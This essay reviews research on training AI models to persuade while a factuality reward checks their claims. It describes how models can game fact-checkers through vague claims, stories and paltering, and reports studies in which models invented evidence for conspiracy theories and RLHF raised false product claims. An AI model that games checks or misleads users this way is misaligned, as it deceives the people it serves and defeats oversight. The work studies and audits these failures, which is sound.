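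The persuasion reward, however, favours overstated confidence, because confident claims usually convince people more. Suppose that belief shift rises by 0.10 times the stated confidence $q$, and that the developer gives the penalty a weight of 0.5. The model chooses $q$ to maximise $0.10q - 0.5(q - p)^2$, where $p$ is its actual confidence, which gives $q = p + 0.10$. A model that is 60% sure would then claim to be 70% sure. Doubling the weight would halve the exaggeration but not remove it, because a squared penalty is tiny for small overstatements. The method also can't score a vague claim such as "a substantial sum", because no outcome would prove it wrong.

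Asking a model to be selective isn't enough. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Mistral-7B to include only information in which it was, for example, 90% confident, then checked how often at least 90% of a biography's claims were true. Only 3.8% of its biographies met the target, compared with 5.5% when the prompt didn't mention confidence. After they fine-tuned the model on biographies with its least confident facts removed, the share rose to 12.6%. At a target of 100%, it rose from zero to 23.6%. Removing doubtful facts is more transparent than making them vague, but the facts that remain are likely to include the most obvious ones.

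The order of training could also help. *Honesty Is a Race* tested a schedule that starts with a high reward for checked answers and then lowers it. On the harder logic task, models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models at the same ratio without the high-reward phase. A developer training a persuasive model could likewise start with a high reward for true, specific claims and lower it once the model's figures were usually right.

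Finally, a developer can audit the finished model with a checker that wasn't used in training, though this would miss any failing that both checkers ignore. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Even under strong verification, the trained model beat the original when judges used the rubric, but lost to it when the same class of judges compared the answers without one. The rubric listed things to include and left out qualities such as factual precision and conciseness. In the same way, if both fact-checkers skip vague sentences, the audit would miss that the model had become vaguer.

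An auditor can also test the checker. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) adds a stock phrase such as "the document discusses" to summaries, which leaves their accuracy unchanged, and compares the scores before and after. For a persuader, the auditor could replace precise false claims with vague ones and see how much the score improves. A measure like the belief misalignment of Abdulhai and colleagues would catch more, since it would count readers who took "a substantial sum" to mean five billion pounds.

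## Replacing evidence with stories, emotion and moral appeals

A model can avoid the fact-checker more completely with stories, emotion and moral appeals than with vague claims, which still assert something about the subject. In the private schools case, it could describe a teacher who buys her pupils' exercise books, ask the reader to imagine being one of those pupils, or argue that a decent country puts its poorest children first. The checker finds almost nothing to rate in these, so a factuality reward has little effect on them.

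Suppose the first draft of a message makes ten checkable claims, eight of them true, and the model can revise it in two ways.

| Version | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Both false claims removed | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Three safest claims and a story | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Both revisions score 100%, but the story version has less than half the true evidence of the first draft. It is also easier to write, because removing the two false claims requires the model to know which ones they are. If it is about 80% sure of all ten, it can't pick out the false ones, but it can still replace claims with a story. So a reward for precision favours the switch to a story most where the model is least able to correct its own mistakes. Counting true claims minus false ones would rank the second version first, with 8 points against 6 for the draft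 and 3 for the story.

Moral arguments, like other value claims, have a proper place in political debate. The worry is that training could lead a model to replace evidence with appeals because appeals are harder to fact-check, regardless of what the question calls for. The persuasion reward could prevent this if facts persuade people much better than stories do.

### Eight ways to argue

The largest comparison comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation with their British participants. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others told it to:

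- give facts and evidence
- tell stories
- show that other people agree (norms)
- tie the position to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing)
- draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament

The eighth prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. Averaged across the studies, the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next-best prompt's was 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, so a model that swapped facts for moral reframing would lose more than a fifth of its persuasive effect. These results fit poorly with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people resist facts that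 go against their group and respond better to appeals that match their identity.

The information prompt lowered accuracy in GPT-4.5, as it did in GPT-4o. In one study, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate under this prompt and 70% under the others, and in another the figures were 72% and 82%. Suppose a developer measures belief change and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies precision by a weight, and rewards the sum. Going by the first study, dropping the information prompt would lower belief change by about 0.023 and raise precision by 0.14, so the reward would rise if the weight were above about 0.16. The threshold for GPT-4.5 is probably higher, because the information prompt increased its persuasiveness more than that of an older version of GPT-4o.

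Information density partly explains the ranking. The information prompt produced the most checkable claims, and the slope of 0.30 points of persuasion per claim has a fairly narrow interval, from 0.23 to 0.38. The correlation between density and persuasion is far less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate it at 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The slope measures how much persuasion rises with each claim on average, while the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow that line, and eight prompts per study are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The researchers also randomised the prompts, not the claims. A model told to give evidence may also organise its argument better, which could account for part of the 0.30 points.

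### Taking the evidence out of a conversation

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of evidence more directly, by removing it. US adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They rated their belief again after an AI model argued against the theory. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

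| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI presents the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence for it | 10.3 |
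| The rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| The AI persuades without facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one, and its effect was about two thirds smaller. The estimated difference, adjusted for starting beliefs, was 7.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.4. The remaining 3.8 points may not all be persuasion, because participants in a second experiment who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points.

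The experiment may have missed effects of the other six changes, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. The second experiment also replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, which kept an estimated 79% of the effect. So evidence works in a short message too, at least when it answers the reader's own reasons.

Without evidence, the model switched to analogies and stories, as a factuality reward might also cause a model to do. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the opening messages for 16 strategies, which they grouped into five families. Each standard deviation increase in a message's score for facts and evidence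 was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and the same increase for sources and experts with a 3.2-point fall. The estimates for stories, empathy and rapport were all slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment's randomised comparison.

A loss of two thirds is probably too pessimistic for a persuader under a factuality reward, because the prompt banned reasoning as well as facts. A checker that rates only facts would not penalize an argument such as "a secret shared by thousands of people would have leaked by now", so a trained model could drop its doubtful figures and keep its logic. No experiment in the series removed only the facts.

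### How many claims a persuader needs

If the number of claims matters as much as the slope suggests, slowing a model down should make it less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this as part of a contest between AI models and people, including winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the attitude experiments, models using the information prompt beat every group. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

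The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in one group of conversations, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and exactly as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

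Participants who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. They rated how well it understood them about 7 points lower. The restriction therefore affected the information in the conversation more than its warmth, but it changed the speed and length of the replies as well as the number of claims.

Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase that implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly (+1.0 points, interval −0.5 to +2.5). After coaching, they tied with an AI that made more than twice as many claims, so people can apparently make up for fewer facts in some other way. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations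 were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones. The persuaders were not randomly assigned an approach, so this result may reflect skilled storytellers choosing stories.

Each additional claim also adds less persuasion as the number of claims grows. At 0.30 points each, 25 fewer claims should have lowered the slowed AI's persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Similarly, short replies in *Just the Facts* contained a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, which fits this pattern. If the whole 4.2-point loss came from having fewer claims, persuasion would grow as $b \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of claims and $b$ is about 3.73. Dropping one claim out of 37 would then reduce persuasion by 0.10 points, and dropping one out of 12 would reduce it by 0.32.

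This gives a rough way to predict how far a penalty for false claims would push a model towards stories. Let $p$ be the share of its claims that are true, $c$ the charge for a false claim in points of persuasion, and $s$ the persuasion that a story would add in the space of one claim. The model gains from replacing claims with stories until

$$\frac{b}{n} = c\,(1 - p) + s$$

The table uses 81% for $p$, the overall accuracy in the British experiments.

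| Charge per false claim | Claims left if stories add nothing | Claims left if a story adds 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 19 |
| 1 point | 20 | 10 |
| 3 points | 7 | 5 |

On these assumptions the switch would be partial. A chatty model could give up most of its claims with little loss, but the last few would be worth keeping. If it dropped its most doubtful claims first, $p$ would rise and it would keep more of the rest. The estimate of $b$ comes from a single comparison, so the table shows the shape of the effect better than its size.

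Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured accuracy by checking the claims with a web-search model. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Even if the persuasion reward were based on human opinion change, only the factuality reward would therefore train the model to keep its claims true.

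### Where appeals work as well as evidence

The case for using evidence is weaker when the aim is to make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website.

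Their second experiment compared eight strategies. All of them raised petition signing, but facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6, and a prompt combining every strategy added 23.7. Emotional activation, which used vivid imagery and moral outrage, added between 16.2 and 20.6. Issue facts were among the best strategies for changing attitudes towards the petitions, as in the earlier experiments. A strategy's effect on attitudes did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing.

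Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. People who already agree with a cause need encouragement to act more than they need evidence.

This means that, in joint training, the persuasion reward can't be relied on to keep the model using evidence. A model rewarded for signatures loses nothing by dropping facts about the issue, and may gain several points. The planning and commitment strategies also give a fact-checker little to rate, because questions such as "Could you sign it this evening?" contain no factual claims. Both rewards would then push the model away from evidence. The strategies had fairly similar effects, though, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues point out that getting people to engage at all may matter more than the choice of technique.

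The evidence on donations is less clear. In a fundraising study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so facts about the act itself can help fundraising. But participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion mechanisms in the questionnaire, including emotional activation. No version of the AI argued without facts, so the study can't show whether an emotional appeal without them would have raised as much. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

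Other evidence in favour of stories is weaker. *ARGUS* (2026) trained models to rate how story-like comments were on *ChangeMyView*, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. These ratings helped predict which comments persuaded, but people choose when to tell a story and may do so more often on topics where minds change more easily. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined 73 people who had changed their opinion after talking to a language model. They rated its personal stories as persuasive 50% of the time, the highest figure for any strategy, and its logical appeals 34% of the time. Because everyone in that group had changed their mind, the figures don't show how often either approach fails.

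*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which emotionally framed messages written by language models appeared less persuasive than ones that relied on logical reasoning.

Recent results don't support the idea that stories beat facts with people who have entrenched views, the audience for whom one might most expect it. In *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation reduced belief at every starting level, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. In the second experiment, it reduced belief by 9.8 points among people who rated the theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even where most of a participant's friends and family shared the belief, it reduced belief by 7.3 points. The participants were paid volunteers, though,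 and the most committed believers may avoid such studies.

### Detecting the switch during training

Factual precision alone can't show whether a model has stopped arguing from evidence, because precision can also rise when the model becomes more careful. A developer could give each saved version of the model the same prompts and track precision, the number of checkable claims, and the mix of evidence, stories, emotion and moral appeals.

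| Change in the model | Precision | Checkable claims | Stories and emotional appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks its facts better | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Makes its claims vaguer | Rises | Fall | Steady |
| Replaces evidence with appeals | Rises | Fall | Rise |
| Writes shorter messages | Steady | Fall, but not per 100 words | Steady |

The bottom row accounts for reply length, which can make claim counts misleading. When Costello and colleagues asked for short replies, the number of claims per conversation fell from 26.2 to 17.7, but the number per 100 words rose from about 2.1 to 3.0 because the AI cut its rapport-building and kept most of its evidence.

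Their coding scheme would suit this kind of monitoring. One language model extracted the claims, and another sorted them into six types, including specific empirical claims, moral or political judgements, and general statements. The sorting matters because the total number of claims understates the change. The version without evidence made only 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, about 95% fewer than the roughly 13 in the other versions. Those 0.7 were 9.9% of its claims, so it made about seven claims in total, which is only about three quarters fewer than the standard version.

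A second training run with the same persuasion reward and no factuality term would help identify the cause. In the British experiments, selecting replies for persuasiveness increased the number of claims. If that number rises without the factuality term and falls with it, the factuality reward is the likely reason. Both runs should use the same simulated receiver, because a receiver that finds stories more moving than people do would produce a switch by itself. A developer with some human testers could also ask them how much they learned. That rating fell sharply when the slowed AI made fewer claims, although it doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

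None of the joint-training experiments described earlier reported all three measures. Wei and colleagues collected much of the necessary data, since their auditor also recorded permitted appeals, such as those to guilt and fear, but their totals for penalised models mostly cover the forbidden strategies. A prosecutor that had replaced evidence with appeals to pity for the victim would therefore look much the same in those totals as one that had stuck more closely to the case file.

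## How evidence for the advocated position limits accurate persuasion

How persuasive a model can be with true claims depends on the position it defends. A model arguing that private schools should pay VAT can cite revenue estimates, pupil numbers and named economists. A model arguing that NASA staged the Moon landings has a few odd-looking photographs, and once it has used those, it must invent evidence or stop. Each position therefore has its own Pareto frontier, and averaging many positions in one plot would hide the differences.

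The rough estimate that persuasion grows as $3.73 \ln n$ points, where $n$ is the number of claims, suggests how far apart the frontiers could be. The table compares a position supported by 40 true facts with one supported by only 5. The comparison assumes that the model uses the true facts first and that false claims persuade as well as true ones.

| Claims made | Persuasion (points) | Precision with 40 true facts | Precision with 5 true facts |
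|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 100% | 50% |
| 25 | 12.0 | 100% | 20% |

Over this range, staying accurate does not make the case for the well-supported position less persuasive, but every gain beyond 6 points for the other position comes from false claims. The assumption that false claims persuade as well as true ones fits the British experiments on political issues, but it may fail for claims that readers can easily recognize as false.

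### What a truthful prosecutor can achieve

Economists have worked out how much a speaker who never lies can influence a fully rational listener. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result.

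The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them all. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions while reporting every result truthfully.

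This investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she acquits everyone, she is right about 70 defendants. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is still right about 70, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits.

Let $\mu_0$ be the starting probability of guilt and $t$ the probability at which the judge convicts. At least a share $t$ of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only a share $\mu_0$ of all defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most a share $\mu_0 / t$ of all defendants.

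| Starting probability of guilt | Convictions with a perfect investigation | Ceiling when the judge needs 0.5 | Ceiling when she needs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% | 63% |

At a starting probability of 0.05, the prosecutor can add only five innocent people to the five guilty ones, so at most 10% of defendants can be convicted. A truthful persuader can rarely succeed when the position is unlikely to be true, and even more rarely when the audience demands strong proof.

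The judge's belief ends at 0 for 40 defendants and at 0.5 for 60, so its average is still 0.3. The average stays the same for any rational listener, because one who expected new evidence to raise her belief on average would already have raised it. The prosecutor benefits only because the judge's decision changes once her belief reaches a threshold.

The usual training reward, belief shift, equals the change in the listener's belief and has no threshold, so no strategy could earn more than zero on average against a listener of this kind. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.86 on average, so either the juror's starting belief was far too low or, more likely, it trusted the prosecutors too much.

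The 60% figure depends on what economists call commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses his investigation openly and can't distort or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples that come close to this, including American prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused and the requirement that researchers register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. The outcomes would be the same even if the prosecutor could hide results, provided the judge knew which investigation he had run and he could report only things she can verify. A speaker with less power to commit never gains more, so the ceiling also applies to speakers who can lie, as long as the listener is rational and understands their incentives.

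Like the committed prosecutor, a deployed language model has a fixed tendency to pick certain evidence, because its parameters are fixed. But its readers don't know that tendency and can't correct for it, so the theory offers them little protection.

The theory also assumes that speaker and listener start with the same belief. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study the case where their beliefs differ. If a speaker has good reason to think a position is 90% likely and a listener puts it at 30%, the speaker expects full disclosure to raise the listener's belief to 90% on average. An honest advocate of a true but underrated position can therefore change the audience's belief a lot.

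### When silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied speakers who cannot lie but can withhold information. Their models lead to a surprisingly strong result. Suppose houses have energy ratings from 1 to 5, with equally many at each rating, and a seller can either prove a house's rating or say nothing.

If buyers assumed that a house with no stated rating was average, a 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal their ratings. The remaining unstated ratings would be 1 to 3, so buyers would assume a 2. Sellers with a 3 would then reveal theirs, followed by sellers with a 2. In the end only sellers with the worst rating would withhold it, so buyers would be right to assume the worst and no seller could gain by withholding a rating.

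The argument works only if the buyer knows that a rating exists, that the seller has it, and that the seller could prove it. In the house-showing task that Abdulhai and colleagues used, a buyer who cares about five known features might notice that the seller never mentioned the garage. But in political argument, a reader who has never thought about what extra state school places would cost won't notice that a message about VAT leaves out that cost.

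A developer could build this scepticism into the simulated receiver by giving it a list of questions that a fair message should answer and telling it to assume the worst about any the model skips. Omissions would then lower the persuasion reward. But the receiver would treat not knowing an answer the same as hiding it, so the model would have a reason to make one up, as the prosecutors did for the stubborn juror.

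### Training a model in the theory's setting

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned Bayesian persuasion into training environments. They took claims from four collections of human arguments, including the online forum *ChangeMyView*. One language model, the sender, argues for a claim, and another, the receiver, rates its stance from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). The reward is this rating minus the rating the receiver would have given with no message.

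They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 2,700 examples against a fixed Llama-3.1-8B receiver, once with PPO and once with GRPO. The table gives the average gain over three rounds of conversation, including with two receivers not used in training.

| Receiver | Untrained sender | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
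| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The improvement carried over to the other receivers, so the sender learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training, since the untrained sender moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama. The trained sender was still slightly less persuasive than an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 0.42 against the same receiver, and far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.27. With a single message instead of three rounds, training raised the gain against the Llama receiver only from −0.01 to 0.03.

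These receivers are easier to sway than the rational receiver in the theory. If a rational receiver reported the stance closest to its average expectation, a sender could gain at most one point on average, by exploiting the rounding. Mistral moved further than that even before training. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models aren't fully rational receivers, though 45 people who reviewed 149 conversations judged that the Llama receiver mostly updated in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount.

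The experiment also lacks a truthfulness condition. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't misreport his results, but the trained sender writes free text and is rewarded only for the receiver's stance. Cheng and You found that models in these environments relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the proposal, and they describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion. But invented evidence would still look like evidence to the receiver. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning makes small models more persuasive, but it doesn't show how much of the gain they could have made honestly.

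Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim than when it began with low confidence. This only indirectly supports the idea that weak positions have lower frontiers, because the receiver's initial confidence doesn't measure how much evidence exists.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Each person then talked with a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for the theory (promotion) or against it (debunking), and rated their belief again.

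An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a truthful promoter had almost no accurate evidence to use. Participants in the first study started at an average belief of 55, which left a truthful debunker room to move them across most of the scale.

In Studies 1 and 2, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. Study 3 also used the standard model, but the prompt no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments while trying to persuade. The accuracy rows cover checkable claims that support the model's assigned side, and a claim counts as false if the checker rated it below 40.

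| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (truth instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after promotion (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief after debunking (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 10.98 |
| Accuracy of promoting claims (out of 100) | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy of debunking claims (out of 100) | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims in promotion | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
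| False claims in debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it promoted theories about as well as it debunked them, with no significant difference in either study. The standard safeguards made no detectable difference, since the model argued for the theory in 97% of the promotion conversations in both studies. In Study 1, people also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more. This may be partly because participants already half believed the theory, so the promoting model was agreeing with them.

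Debunking did produce large changes in belief more often. In Study 1 it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. A second model also reversed the effect of promotion by correcting the false claims straight afterwards. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The truth instruction made both debunking and promotion more accurate. Debunking stayed about as effective as before, but promotion lost roughly two thirds of its effect. As the theory would suggest, a persuader has to give up far more persuasiveness to become accurate when arguing for false positions than for true ones.

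Costello and colleagues label all the Study 3 results exploratory because they didn't preregister the study. Study 3 also changed the prompt in two ways at once, so we can't tell whether withdrawing the permission or adding the instruction had the larger effect. Its participants were a separate sample, about eleven years younger on average than Study 2's, which complicates comparisons between the two studies. This doesn't affect the comparison between promotion and debunking within Study 3, because participants were randomly assigned to those conditions.

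### Refusals and weaker arguments

The truth instruction reduced promotion partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in 14.8% of the promotion conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

In the other conversations the model did argue for the theory, but less effectively. It kept 64% of the standard model's effect, which is about 7.6 points. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

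$$0.852 \times 7.6 - 0.148 \times 14.4 \approx 4.3$$

which is close to the measured 4.55. Had the model argued for the theory every time with this weaker effect, promotion would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.6, a loss of 4.3 points. Refusals and reversals then account for the remaining 3 or so. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, but on this arithmetic the weaker arguments did slightly more.

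The split is imperfect because the model probably refused most often to promote the theories with the least support, which would leave conversations about theories that were easier to defend. The researchers therefore compared these conversations only with debunking conversations about theories the model would also have agreed to promote. Promotion was still weaker by 3.09 points, but the interval ran from 0.06 to 6.12, so the difference is barely distinguishable from zero.

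### Misleading with true claims

Even when instructed to be truthful, the model raised belief in the theories it promoted, nearly all of which were false. Its claims when promoting averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy, not far below the 89.9 for debunking. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts, drop the context that explains them, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

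For instance, a model could write that the US military secretly seeded clouds during the Vietnam War and that the trails behind aircraft can last for hours. Both statements are true, but a reader might conclude that the trails are chemical spraying, especially if the model leaves out that they consist mostly of ice crystals. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a co-author, said of political chatbots that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

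Some of the effect may have come from ordinary false claims. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation and a 5.9% error rate, most conversations would contain at least one. But promotion also raised belief in the most accurate quarter of conversations, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. This quarter was not selected at random, so its participants may have differed in other ways, such as in the theory they chose.

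*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception by language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which covers true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. A factuality reward acts directly only on fabrication.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured the other two while keeping the facts fixed. They gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. One version of the prompt was neutral and the other gave the model an institutional goal, such as encouraging people to invest. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The largest shift, in Llama 3.1 8B, was about a tenth of one fact.

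The goal mostly changed how the models presented the facts. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. The wording shifted towards the goal by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", and a fact-checker would pass both versions. The judge that scored the wording was told the goal and which facts favoured it, and this could have influenced its ratings.

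Omission probably matters more in open argument than in these summaries. A model asked to summarise six facts has little reason to drop any, whereas one arguing about a conspiracy theory chooses from everything it has learned.

### From an instruction to a reward

The truth-constrained model was instructed to be truthful but wasn't trained with a reward for accuracy. Such training might produce paltering (misleading with true statements) more reliably, and might also remove the refusals that made the instruction work.

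The Study 3 figures can show why. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it balked, belief fell by 0.144. Suppose the conversations in which it balked were as accurate as debunking, at 0.899, compared with 0.856 for promotion. If the reward is belief change plus a weight $\lambda$ times accuracy, balking scores higher only when

$$0.043\,\lambda > 0.221$$

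or when $\lambda$ is above about 5. With any smaller weight, training would push the model to keep arguing for false theories with mostly true claims. This is a rough calculation, since the two kinds of conversation covered different theories, but a fairly strict accuracy reward would evidently struggle to reproduce what the instruction achieved.

Training with a reward that had no term for truth has already increased this kind of behaviour. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded user satisfaction. When a customer asked for a feature and the assistant had no information about whether the product had it, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.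 The model's internal estimates suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts, not confused about them.

Those are false or unfounded claims, which an accuracy reward could discourage. Liang and colleagues also report that paltering became more frequent and more harmful after this training, and an accuracy reward wouldn't penalize that. Penalizing paltering directly would require reliable labels, which are hard to get. In their human studies, agreement on whether text showed paltering and other evasive language was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect). Their automatic judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but this is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable when the majority is often narrow.

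### The same position in different models

The frontier for a position also depends on what the model has learned and what it will say. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people each talk to one of four newer models with its usual safeguards. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model asked to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Argued for the theory | False claims |
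|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When asked to debunk the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. When asked to promote them, GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell.

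Among the three models that usually complied, making more false claims didn't bring more persuasion. Claude made about half as many false claims as Gemini and raised belief more, although the intervals overlap slightly. Gemini and Grok may therefore have been well below the frontier even for false positions. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides accuracy.

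Debunking had a much clearer advantage over promotion in what people said they would post online. Across the models, debunking cut the proportion of participants who said they would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased supportive posting by less than 9 points, and neither increase was quite significant. Rewarding a model for what its audience would say publicly, rather than what they privately believe, might therefore favor true positions. The posts were hypothetical, though, and nobody has trained a model this way.

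Arguing for a political candidate is a less extreme test than arguing for a conspiracy theory. In a *Nature* study, chatbots supported candidates in elections in three countries. According to the journal's press release on Nature Asia, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that political persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know. They note that the inaccuracies were uneven even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

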